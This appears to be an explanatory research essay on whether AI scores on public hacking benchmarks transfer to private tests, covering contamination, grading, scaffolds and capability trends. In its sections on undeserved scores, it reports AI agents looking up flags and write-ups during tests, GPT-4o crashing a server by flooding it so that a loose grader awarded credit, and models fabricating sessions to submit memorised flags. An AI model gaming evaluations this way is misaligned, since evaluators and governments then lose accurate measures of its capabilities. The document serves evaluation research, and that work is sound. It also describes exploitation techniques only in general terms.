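# Do AI gains on public cybersecurity benchmarks carry over to private tests?

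## Security benchmarks and the ways a score can mislead

A cybersecurity benchmark for artificial intelligence is a set of automatically marked hacking tasks. AI developers, governments and academics use these benchmarks to estimate how much a language model would help someone attack or defend a computer system. Many of the tasks are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), security puzzles in which the solver breaks into or analyses a system to recover a secret string called the flag. People write these puzzles for human competitions. Afterwards, players often post write-ups explaining how they solved a task, and many write-ups include the flag.

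Scores on public cybersecurity benchmarks can be hard to interpret. Results on Cybench, one of the best-known sets, have risen steeply since 2024, but anyone can download its tasks, and many of the solutions are online. The models may have become better at hacking, seen the answers before, or both. One way to find out is to look for transfer, meaning that a gain on public tasks comes with a matching gain on held-out tasks that test similar skills. Held-out tasks never entered the model's training data, either because the evaluator kept them secret or because they were written after the training data was collected.

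### A task from start to finish

Suppose a competition in 2023 included a task about an online bakery. The player reads in the description that the owner hides a recipe somewhere in the shop's records, and gets the address of the running shop and a copy of its source code. The copy has a placeholder where the flag should be, because the real flag, say flag{slow-rise-cold-proof}, is only on the live server.

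A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to act as an agent. The scaffold is the software around the model, including its prompts, tools and budget. It gives the model the task description, runs each command the model writes inside a sealed-off Linux machine, and returns the output so the model can choose the next command. In the bakery task, the agent lists the files and reads the code for the order page. It finds that the server checks whether a visitor has logged in, but not whether the order belongs to that visitor. The agent registers an account, places an order and receives order number 212. It then requests order number 1, which is the owner's own test order and has the flag in its delivery note. The agent submits the flag, and a grader compares it with the answer key. The task scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

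Real tasks work the same way. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which the supplied files leak an administrator's password and a type-checking bug lets the attacker skip the one-time code that should come next. The local files again hold a dummy flag, and the real one is on the server. In the paper's main experiments, the agent had at most 15 turns and kept the opening prompt and the last three exchanges in memory.

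### The main public benchmarks

The easiest set is InterCode-CTF. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) took its 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice site that *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) places at high-school level. According to Zhang and colleagues, the tasks took Yang and colleagues about three and a half minutes each on average. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) checked and packaged 200 tasks from 2017 to 2023 from CSAW, New York University's annual competition. Of these, 159 are from 2022 or earlier.

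Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks. Zhang and colleagues drew 17 from HackTheBox (March 2024), 12 from SekaiCTF (October 2022 to August 2023), 9 from Glacier (November 2023) and 2 from HKCert (February 2023). They rate difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each task, from two minutes to almost 25 hours.

Three other benchmarks use flaws in real software. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 critical flaws in free web applications, all of which appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database between 1 May and 14 June 2024. An agent succeeds by achieving any one of eight effects, such as logging in as administrator, copying a secret database table or making the site unresponsive, rather than by finding a flag. In the "one-day" setting, the agent receives the database's description of the flaw. In the "zero-day" setting, it has to find a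 flaw unaided.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with 1,507 memory-safety flaws from 188 projects, disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs to find bugs. In the main task, the agent reads a description of a flaw and must write an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) covers only 41 flaws, all reported in 2024 or later, in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. It gives the agent the patch at the start and grades 16 steps separately to record how far the agent gets, from reaching the faulty line to running its own code.

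There is public information about flaws of this sort, though rarely a tidy write-up. OSS-Fuzz had already generated a crashing input for every flaw in CyberGym, and when building CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues used published attack code wherever they could find it.

### Degrees of secrecy

A public benchmark is a test whose tasks anyone can download, usually with solutions available somewhere. The evaluator of a private benchmark publishes neither tasks nor solutions. In practice secrecy comes in more than two grades:

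- Public tasks with public solutions. InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench belong here. Zhang and colleagues even ship a solution script with every Cybench task, to prove that the task is solvable, and they thank the competition organisers for releasing detailed write-ups.
- Public tasks that an evaluator has selected or repackaged. The evaluator might drop broken tasks, rename files or mix in new material. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, a survey of automated hacking tools, point out the limit of renaming: it stops a model from recognising a target by name, but the model can still remember how the flaw works.
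- Private tasks, which the evaluator wrote or commissioned and has not released.
- Tasks from a competition still running. The tasks are in plain view of every player, but the write-ups normally come after the end, so this protection lasts only as long as the contest.
- Real systems with no known solution. Agents in the CyberGym project turned up 34 previously unknown flaws. Nobody can copy an answer that nobody has, though the evaluator has no answer key either and must judge a success by its effects.

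A task can move down this list when it is made public. According to Peng and colleagues, the security company XBOW commissioned 104 original tasks from penetration-testing firms and kept them confidential until it released the set. XBOW also put canary strings in the files, unique markers that let people check whether the material has ended up in training data.

Using recent tasks also protects a benchmark only for a while. Nearly half of the Cybench tasks came out after December 2023, the training data cutoff for seven of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested. This was a sensible precaution in 2024, but it doesn't help with a model trained in 2026, because its training data may include those tasks.

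### Four causes of an undeserved score

An agent can score on the bakery task without having worked out the attack, and it matters a good deal how.

Training contamination means that benchmark tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data. Suppose a player blogged about the bakery in 2023 and the post went into a later model's training data. In the crude case, the agent submits the correct flag on its first turn, before it has contacted the shop. Peng and colleagues describe something close to this, where a model writes out an entire session, including imagined server replies, and finishes with a memorised flag. A subtler case should worry evaluators more. The model can't reproduce the flag but has learned the trick from the post, so it asks for order number 1 straight away. Because the attack is real and the flag comes from the server, the transcript looks like skill.

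In solution lookup, the agent copies the answer during the test. It searches the web for the name of the bakery, finds the blog post and pastes in the flag. Evaluators have caught agents doing this on Cybench. One of them, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported it in a late 2025 post on cheating in agent evaluations. Even a model trained before the task existed can look up the answer if it has an internet connection and somebody has posted one.

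In a case of flag exposure, the test environment itself reveals the flag without the intended attack. In the bakery example, whoever packaged the task leaves a configuration file containing the answer key where the agent can read it. The agent then finds the flag by searching the disk for anything that begins with "flag{". CAISI found that it had made this mistake with a Cybench task. CAISI's post groups lookups and exposed flags together as "solution contamination", but they need different fixes, because cutting the internet connection stops a lookup but doesn't remove an exposed flag.

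The remaining cause is a grader loophole, where the marking program awards the point although the agent has not done the task. If the bakery's grader checked only the format of an answer, the agent could submit the placeholder from the source code and score 1. Requiring an exact match with the flag prevents this. Loopholes are harder to close in benchmarks without flags. Exploitation is open-ended, so most graders check the outcome and ignore the method, as Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. One CVE-Bench task asked for a specially built request that would send a server into an infinite loop. CAISI observed GPT-4o instead sending the server an endless stream of random data until it stopped responding, and the grader awarded the point because the site was down.

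Zhu and colleagues gave an agent called AutoGPT the description of a flaw in one page of a payroll program, and it broke in through a different, easier flaw in the login form. This was a genuine attack on a real application, so calling the score undeserved seems too strong, but the score doesn't show whether the agent could exploit the flaw it was given. In the same experiments, AutoGPT did better over five attempts without the descriptions than with them, apparently because it could then look for whichever flaw was easiest to exploit.

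Keeping tasks secret prevents training contamination and solution lookup, since both need a copy of the solution outside the test. If the bakery task had never appeared in a competition, there would be no blog post with the solution to train on or find. However, an evaluator who runs a private task on a developer's servers reveals it to the developer. Secrecy also doesn't fix the stray configuration file or the faulty grader, which are flaws in the test itself. CAISI found its grader loopholes on an unpublished version of CVE-Bench that combined some of the public tasks with private ones.

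Secrecy might even make such faults last longer, because fewer people can look for them. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that version 2.0 of the public CVE-Bench included fixes after an audit found problems with its grading. Good engineering helps more than secrecy does. For instance, the ExploitBench grader puts a fresh random number in memory and checks whether the agent's exploit can read it back, over several rounds. It takes the result through a separate channel, so printing the expected value achieves nothing.

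So keeping a test private does not by itself make its scores reliable. If a model does better on public tasks than on private ones, memorization may not explain the whole gap, because the public tasks may also be easier or have more loopholes.

### Attempts, scaffolds and budgets

Even an honest score depends on how many tries the agent had. Evaluators report pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

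pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a pass@1 of 10%, a pass@5 of 41% and a pass@10 of 65%. For a whole benchmark, there is no simple way to convert a score at one k to another, because the result depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% at any k, while a model with a 50% chance on every task scores 50% at k = 1 and 97% at k = 5. A higher k also gives the model more chances to recall a flag or find it by luck, and one such success in ten attempts is enough for the task to count as solved at k = 10.

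In Cybench's first results, scores depended on both the number of attempts and the scaffold. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks with a single attempt and 17.5% when Zhang and colleagues took the best of three. Changing the scaffold mattered about as much. On best of three, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied at 17.5% with the standard scaffold, but with one that kept a terminal session open, Claude rose to 20% and GPT-4o fell to 10%. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so these are differences of a few tasks and partly noise, but anyone who saw only the second pair of scores would have thought Claude twice as good as GPT-4o. The scaffold made a larger difference on CVE-Bench. With GPT-4o and five attempts in the one-day setting, the agent designed for Cybench scored 2.5%, while a team of specialised agents with an automatic database-attack tool scored about 13%.

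The other large influence on scores is how much reasoning and time a model is allowed. On CyberGym, GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% when Wang and colleagues turned on extended thinking, while Claude Sonnet 4 barely moved from 17.9%. That one setting reversed the ranking of the two models. Longer time limits also help some models more than others. Yan reports that on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exploitation tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos solved 157 tasks with a two-hour limit and 204 with a six-hour limit, whereas Opus 4.6 stopped making progress within half an hour.

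Any limit on a run favours some models over others. Lee and Brumley argue that a cost cap penalises models with expensive tokens, and a time cap penalises models whose provider is slow that day. They note that some models got roughly eight times as many turns as others under ExploitGym's two-hour limit. They instead cap turns at 300, which is probably the fairest of the three options, though turns can differ in how much reasoning they contain. They also report that GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code through one V8 flaw when it used OpenAI's command-line tool, but fell just short with the plain scaffold that every model shared.

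Finally, two scores under one benchmark's name may not come from the same test. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* leaves out some InterCode-CTF tasks as unsolvable, so its score is a percentage of fewer tasks. *CyberEvolver* lists a 90% result from February 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on version 1.0 of CVE-Bench, but runs its own experiments on version 2.1, which has the repaired grading and a different set of attack goals. Comparing those results would show little about the models, as would comparing a public score with a private one that used a different scaffold, budget or value of k.

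## The memorisation argument and what it predicts

The claim that models merely memorise public security tasks has three versions of different strength, depending on what the model has memorised. In flag recall, it has memorised the flag itself, as when the agent submits the bakery's flag on its first turn. In path recall, it has memorised the steps that solve this particular task, as when the agent goes straight to order number 1. In technique recall, it has learned from descriptions of hundreds of sites that fail to check who owns an order, and it tries to open other customers' orders on any site that numbers them. It may have no memory of the bakery.

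### What each strength means for new tasks

Flag recall would make a public score useless for predicting performance on new tasks, because a model that couldn't hack anything might score 100%, and the next competition will have different flags. Flag recall does happen. Peng and colleagues cite tests of an agent called EnIGMA on InterCode-CTF, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented server replies in 38.4% of its runs and had a solution leakage rate of 14.1%. They think this behaviour is mostly a breakdown that happens when a task is too hard for the model. An evaluator can easily rule out flag recall by changing the flag.

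Changing the flag does not prevent path recall, because the remembered steps also retrieve the new flag. An evaluator would still learn a little from a score that rests on path recall, since the agent has to carry out the steps on a live server and recover when one fails, but would not learn whether the agent can find a flaw unaided. The agent has no remembered path for a new task, so the score would predict performance on new tasks almost as badly as it would with flag recall.

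Technique recall is much less damaging. Many real sites have the bakery's flaw, and a model that knows the flaw well will solve tasks involving it that it has never seen. The public score is a reasonable forecast if the new tasks need roughly the same mix of techniques. It would overestimate performance on tasks that need a trick nobody has written up.

Technique recall is also very hard to tell from skill, partly because human players acquire much of their skill by reading write-ups. An agent that recognises a familiar flaw may type the same commands as one that works it out from first principles, and Peng and colleagues doubt that current tests can separate the two. Disguising the task doesn't solve the problem. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) distinguishes verbatim memorisation, which an evaluator can counter by rewording the question, from distributed memorisation,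 which only genuinely new material can reveal. For hacking tasks, that would have to mean a new technique or an unusual combination of old ones, and nobody outside the developer knows exactly which techniques a model's training data covers. Experiments that train a model on write-ups of some tasks and test it on others can get closer to separating recall from skill.

A model might also learn what one benchmark's tasks tend to be like, which falls somewhere between path recall and technique recall. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3, a small language model with public training data, on copies or close variants of half the questions in a benchmark. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on the half the model had practised and by about the same on the other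 half. Accuracy didn't change on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, but that control is weak because Olmo scored close to chance on the puzzles before this training.

Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, because the gains carry over to unseen items from the same benchmark but mostly don't carry over to related benchmarks. They did not test any security benchmarks. But if the pattern holds for hacking tasks, training on years of CSAW tasks could raise a model's score on next year's unpublished CSAW tasks without making it much better at anything else. A private test by the same organisers would not show that the improvement was this narrow.

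### The case for memory and the case for skill

The memorisation argument starts from the premise that training data probably contains a lot of benchmark material. Developers filter out test items, but Spiesberger and colleagues found that the usual filters miss items with the same content in different words. In Olmo's training data, they found at least one such duplicate for 76% of the problems in a programming-contest benchmark, although they searched only 1% of the pretraining text. No single filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. A write-up that explains a CTF challenge without copying its text could presumably pass these filters too.

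Scores also look worse on new tasks. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) reports that agents solved 14.4% of the tasks it used from NYU CTF Bench but only 6.3% of the tasks in live competitions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pass-or-fail mark can't show whether an agent reasoned its way to the flag or was familiar with the benchmark. Such familiarity could explain why public scores are rising as well as why they are high. Write-ups accumulate online, so each new generation of models may train on more of them, and public scores could climb even if hacking ability did not improve.

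The memorisation argument has to distinguish what a model remembers from what it looks up during a test, and He and colleagues confuse the two. Lee and colleagues found 71 cases in which an agent with a web search tool looked up flags and write-ups during the test. In a separate experiment, they told agents without the search tool to ignore any prior knowledge of the task, and success fell by 29%. He and colleagues describe the 71 cases as flags retrieved from training data, and say that success fell by 29% once these were removed. The 71 lookups are a serious problem for the benchmark, but they are not evidence of what the models had memorised.

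*Watching Agents Work*, a behavioural audit by Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, makes the most direct argument that high scores reflect skill rather than memorisation. Koyalwar tested Claude models and several open-weight models on 54 vulnerable websites. The agents had no source code, description or hints, and every deployment of a site generated a new flag. Koyalwar concludes that the models "are not recalling this work, they are doing it", and suspects that real progress explains more of the high scores than leaked solutions do.

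Two of Koyalwar's other observations seem to me stronger than the fresh flags, which rule out flag recall and nothing more.

About half of the successful runs left the intended path, and some of those used a different exploit, which is hard to explain if the agent was replaying a write-up. Of the 54 failed runs that Koyalwar read by hand, 46 had attacked the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack. If agents seldom fail because they don't know the technique, a rising score probably reflects better execution, which a model can't simply copy from a write-up.

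Koyalwar also reports that most solves began with the agent guessing the flaw almost at once, with remarks such as "this screams SSRF" (server-side request forgery, where an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf). This looks like recall of techniques, and Koyalwar accepts pattern matching on this scale as a skill. Both sides can therefore agree that models recognise familiar flaws, but they disagree about how much of a public score depends on remembering particular tasks and how much recognition helps on unfamiliar ones. Held-out tasks can help answer both questions.

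### Transfer of level, ranking and gains

Transfer of level means that a model gets the same score on public and held-out tasks. Testing for it requires two equally hard sets of tasks, which are difficult to make. Even rewording a question can change its difficulty. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared original and paraphrased questions from four general benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. The gap was as large for models deliberately trained on the test, and it arose because the paraphrases were harder for all the models.

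Transfer of ranking means that models finish in the same order on both sets. The sets needn't be equally hard, but the evaluator has to run many models on both under the same conditions. When Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on the original questions and again on the paraphrases, the rank correlation was 0.997, where 1 would mean an identical order. No model moved more than three places. A model they knew to be heavily contaminated dropped 17 places on a maths benchmark, so their method can detect uneven contamination, but not contamination that raises every model's score equally.

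A stable ranking helps someone choose between models, but it is much less useful to a government that wants to know how capable the best model is, because every score could be inflated. A high correlation is also easier to get when the models range from very weak to very strong, as these did, than when they are all close to the frontier.

Gains transfer if a newer model scores higher than an older one on both the public and the private set. Testing this requires running two models, or preferably a longer series, on both sets with the same scaffold, budget and number of attempts. A model that has improved a little and memorised a lot will also score higher on both sets, so a stricter test is whether the two gains are the same size. Percentage points are a poor measure of this, since a model at 90% can gain only 10 more.

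### Putting easy and hard tests on one scale

Item response models, which come from research on human exams, offer a better scale. They give each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that an AI model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

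When ability (θ) equals difficulty (b), the chance of success is 50%. The log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal θ − b. If ability rises by 2, the log-odds rise by 2 on every task, easy or hard. CAISI uses this version to place AI models on a single capability scale.

Contamination needs one more term, which applies only to exposed tasks:

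log-odds of success = θ − b + cE.

Here E is 1 if the task's solution was in the model's training data and 0 if it wasn't, and c is the size of the bonus from having seen it.

Exam researchers have a similar problem with students who know some questions in advance. According to *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, most methods of catching them in adaptive computer tests compare responses to new and repeated questions. *Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy* (Severo, Silva-Pereira and colleagues, 2019) did this for medical exams in Porto that reused about 20% of their questions. Its model gives each student a true ability, measured on the new questions, and a second ability that applies only to reused questions the student had already seen. The study estimated that between 1.2% and 3.7% of students had advance knowledge. In simulations, the method caught between 60% and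 91% of such students.

### A worked example

Suppose an older AI model has ability 0, the public tasks have difficulty 0, and the private tasks have difficulty 1.5. The older model then solves 50% of the public tasks and 18% of the private ones. There are two possible cases for a newer model.

In the first scenario, the progress is real and the newer model's ability rises to 2. In the second, its ability rises only to 1, but it has seen solutions to half the public tasks and gets a bonus of 1.5 on each of those. It solves 92% of the public tasks whose solutions it has seen and 73% of the others, an average of about 83%.

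| | Public score | Private score | Public log-odds gain | Private log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 18% | – | – |
| Newer model, real progress | 88% | 62% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Newer model, partly memorised | 83% | 38% | 1.6 | 1.0 |

If the progress is real, the newer model still scores 26 points lower on the private tasks than on the public ones, only because the private tasks are harder. A lower private score alone therefore does not prove memorisation. The older model's gap was 32 points, and in log-odds the gap is 1.5 for both models.

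With partial memorisation, both scores again rise and the two models stay in the same order, so the ranking transfers and, in the weak sense, so do the gains. But the log-odds gap between public and private tasks widens from 1.5 to about 2.1. Someone who saw only the public score of 83% and knew how hard the private tasks were would estimate the newer model's ability at about 1.6 and expect it to solve 52% of them, but it solves 38%.

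Contamination shows up as a score gap that varies with exposure. The clearest evidence in the example comes from within the public benchmark, where the older model solves 50% of each half, while the newer one solves 92% of the exposed half and 73% of the rest. If the exposed half were easier, the older model would have done better on it too.

### How the comparison can go wrong

If an analyst leaves out the contamination term, the fit can treat a contaminated task as an easy one. Suppose the data covers only recent models, all trained on the same write-ups. The exposed tasks, whose true difficulty is 0, then get an estimated difficulty of −1.5, and the formula fits perfectly. To detect the contamination, the analyst needs results from models that haven't seen the solutions, such as the older model. It solves those tasks only half the time, so no single difficulty fits every model.

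Finding suitable unexposed models is hard because newer models tend to be both more exposed and more capable. Xiao and Cheng first tried sorting models by whether their training data ended before or after a benchmark came out. In one collection of 12 models, nine of the 11 benchmarks had no unexposed model. In a larger collection of 69, the only unexposed models were a few old, weak ones. The estimated effect of exposure on a maths benchmark there was +1.7 or −0.8 in log-odds, depending on how they averaged the questions. They got a stable estimate, about +0.25, only with a benchmark from the middle of the period, where exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

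Unequal gains can also occur without memorisation. The Rasch model assumes that the chance of success rises equally steeply with ability on every task. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) also gives each question a discrimination, which sets how steep that rise is. If the private tasks had half the discrimination of the public ones, a real increase in ability from 0 to 2 would raise the private score from 32% to 56%. That is a log-odds gain of 1.0, compared with 2.0 on the public tasks, which is a bigger mismatch than in the memorised case.

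A wide spread of difficulty also distorts the comparison if the evaluator has only total scores. If half the tasks in a benchmark have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty 3, the same progress from 0 to 2 raises the total from 50% to only 63%, a log-odds gain of about 0.5, because nearly all the easy tasks were already solved and most of the hard ones remain unsolved. Using results for individual tasks avoids this problem but doesn't remove the noise near the top of the scale, where going from 38 to 39 solved tasks out of 40 adds 0.7 to the log-odds, compared with 0.1 for going from 20 to 21.

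Equal gains on public and private tasks can also mislead. If shallow generalisation occurs in hacking tasks, private tasks that resemble the public ones might get part of the bonus. If the private tasks in the memorised case get a bonus of 0.5, the newer model solves 50% of them. The private log-odds gain is then 1.5, close to the public gain of 1.6, although ability has risen by only 1. An evaluator can guard against this by including private tasks written by different people, in a different style and with different kinds of flaw.

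## Scores on public and private tests over time

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, has published scores on both public and private tests for roughly the same period. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that scores on Cybench, a public benchmark, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. On the hardest tier of the company's own unpublished tasks, models scored close to zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. If the Cybench gains came only from memorised solutions, the private scores should have stayed near zero.

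### Cybench and the Atomic Tasks

Most models scored below 25% on Cybench through late 2024, and scores rose most steeply in the second half of 2025. The earliest dates are presumably the models' release dates, since Cybench only appeared in August 2024. The final score of 82% is probably from Claude Opus 4.5. Peters's *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) notes that Anthropic reported a score of about 82%, with one attempt per task, in the model's system card (a developer's document describing a model's test results).

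Irregular calls its private tasks Atomic Tasks because each one isolates a basic skill, such as cryptographic analysis or taking control of a program through a flaw in its compiled code. Experts write the tasks to avoid overlap with published challenges. The company keeps the designs private and publishes only averages for the easy, medium and hard tiers. A hard task may require the agent to chain several flaws together, work out an undocumented network protocol or break an encryption scheme invented for the test. The bakery task has just one missing check, so it would presumably count as easy.

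The two rises appear similar in size when measured in log-odds. The rise from 10% to 82% is a gain of 3.7. The hard tier started "near zero", so its gain is 3.3 if that means 5% and 5.0 if it means 1%. Neither figure shows the large shortfall on private tests that the memorisation argument implies.

The timing of the Cybench jump is poor evidence on its own, because contamination could also produce a jump in late 2025. The newest tasks date from March 2024, so the models of late 2025 may have been among the first to train on a full set of write-ups. But contamination would not produce a jump at about the same time on tasks that have no write-ups.

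### Weak points in the comparison

The Cybench curve combines results from many sources. Developers ran the tests themselves with their own scaffolds, and some used only a subset of the tasks. If a developer left out three tasks that its model would have failed, a score of 82% on the other 37 would be 76% on the full 40.

Irregular also notes that some older models' scores on the chart, which it credits to Cybench, "have been adjusted downwards due to data contamination". It doesn't name the models, give the size of the reductions or say whether the problem was training contamination or solution lookup. Lowering old scores makes the rise look steeper, but probably not by enough to matter here, since the log-odds gain would still be 2.9 if the series had started at 20% instead of 10%. A bigger concern is that Irregular gives no indication that anyone has checked the newer models' scores in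 the same way.

The private curve can also rise because a weak model has dropped out of the group, since each point is an average over the most capable models available at the time. But this can't explain much of the jump on the hard tier. If the group had four models, at least three must have solved hard tasks for the average to reach 60%, because perfect scores from only two would bring it to 50%.

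Some of the improvement may come from changes to the scaffold, the software around the model. Irregular says that its data points come from different scaffolding setups, and it attributes the late jump to better scaffolds and tools, better-curated training data and better reasoning. The agents did get better at hacking, because the tasks are unpublished and a better scaffold couldn't have helped them recall solutions. Running a 2024 model with the late-2025 scaffold would show how much of the improvement came from the scaffold, but Irregular reports no such test.

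Irregular doesn't say how many tasks each tier contains or how many attempts the agents had, so outsiders can't calculate a proper margin of error for the 60%. With 14 hard tasks and one attempt at each, the margin would be about 26 percentage points either way. The true success rate would then be uncertain, but a rise from zero to 60% could not be due to chance. Irregular also sells evaluations, so it benefits commercially from finding that public benchmarks are unreliable while models are becoming more dangerous. That is a reason to look for the same pattern in somebody else's tests, though it doesn't show that Irregular's numbers are wrong.

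The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, reports a similar rise. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete AISI's expert-level CTF tasks before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Some of this rise may come from letting models use more tokens (the word fragments they read and write). In AISI's chart for these tasks, every model could use up to 50 million tokens, but the chart starts only in August 2025.

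### Time horizons

Time horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to complete it, which makes it easier to compare test suites of different difficulty. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software engineering, and Peters (2025) applied it to hacking in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*.

The method uses an item response model and sets each task's difficulty to the logarithm of the human time. The odds of success then take a simple form:

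odds of success = (h / t)^a

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and a is the discrimination, or steepness, of the curve. The model's 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a is 1 and h is 60 minutes, the model has even odds on a 60-minute task and odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, on a 15-minute task, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. An analyst fits a curve for each model, plots the horizons against release dates and calculates how long the horizons take to double.

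Peters tested nine models, released between 2019 and June 2025, on tasks from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and a public set of command-line exercises, plus 200 very short exercises written for the study. The leading models' 50% horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, doubled about every five months and was about six minutes for the best model. Peters thinks it nearly certain that many of the tasks were in the models' training data, and several times caught models searching for write-ups before restricting their network access.

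Under the formula, growth rates are easier to compare between suites than levels are. If every human time in a suite is too short by a factor of four, every model's horizon is too short by the same factor, but the doubling time doesn't change. Peters's human times are probably too short, because the Cybench times are mostly those of the fastest team in the original competition, and they anchored the estimates for the other CTF tasks. When a reader raised the problem, Peters agreed that it could help explain why the horizons were only about a tenth as long as METR's for software.

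Different studies can report very different levels. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a 2026 study by Lyptus Research that used the same method with the help of ten security professionals. In that study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February 2026, had 50% horizons of roughly three hours. Going from six minutes to three hours in eight months would require a doubling about every seven weeks, much faster than either study's trend, so most of the difference must come from how the studies measured horizons. For instance, Peters allowed at most 25 tool calls per task, while Lyptus allowed two million tokens.

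Contamination can also cancel out of a growth rate, but only if it helps every model equally. Suppose a is 1 and training on write-ups adds 1.5 to a model's log-odds on every task. The model's horizon is then 4.5 times too long, or slightly more than two doublings. Peters's series covers 67 months, or about 13 doublings, so if the newest models had this bonus and the oldest did not, the true doubling time would be only slightly longer, at about six months instead of five. Between June 2024 and June 2025, though, the trend adds only 2.4 doublings, and a bonus of this size that arrived during that year would account for nearly all of them. The memorisation argument therefore casts much more doubt on the recent trend on public tasks than on the long-run trend.

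The long-run trend also has a problem at its early end, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not act as agents and Peters entered zeros for them on all the CTF tasks. Extrapolating back from six minutes with a five-month doubling time gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a thirtieth of a second, which is shorter than any task in the study.

### Growth on AISI's own suite

AISI has enough tasks of its own to estimate a separate trend. Its "narrow" suite contains self-contained tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks and uses expert estimates of their times for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of the doubling time, made in November 2025 and February 2026.

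| Study | Period or date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Models from 2019 to mid-2025 | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI | Estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI | Estimate of February 2026, for growth since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

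If memorization explained much of the public trend, horizons should grow more slowly on tasks the models haven't seen. AISI's estimate of 8 months fits that prediction, but its later estimate of 4.7 months does not. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model, so it doesn't depend on one unusual result. But AISI's estimate nearly halved in three months, which makes it too unstable to reveal a modest contamination effect. Two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, have since far exceeded both of AISI's trends.

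AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists 96 tasks in the full suite. A 70-task subset, used for comparisons with older models, has 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 at apprentice level, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. AISI doesn't say how many of the tasks it wrote or has kept unpublished, so its trend can't count as a purely private series. The trend is still evidence from a different set of tasks, tested by an organisation with nothing to sell.

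Progress in software engineering may be better evidence against memorisation. AISI calculates from METR's results that time horizons for software engineering have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, and CTF write-ups can't have raised those scores much. If hacking and programming improve at about the same pace, a common cause such as better reasoning is more likely than more leaked flags. But software benchmarks have contamination problems too, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

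### "The Last Ones"

AISI also tests models on a cyber range, a simulated network that an agent must attack. The range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network, with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to one part and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

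An agent can use up to 100 million tokens in a run. AISI records how many steps it completes, so a failed run still provides information. Results have improved quickly over about nine months of model releases.

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | about 11 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
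| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | not given | 6 of 10 |
| Most capable US models (July 2026) | 28.5 | up to 7 of 10 |

The last row comes from a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). The open-weight models in that assessment completed far fewer steps, with Kimi K3 averaging 17 and GLM-5.2 averaging 11. The figure for Opus 4.5 is approximate, based on AISI's finding that it got about as far as GLM-5.2.

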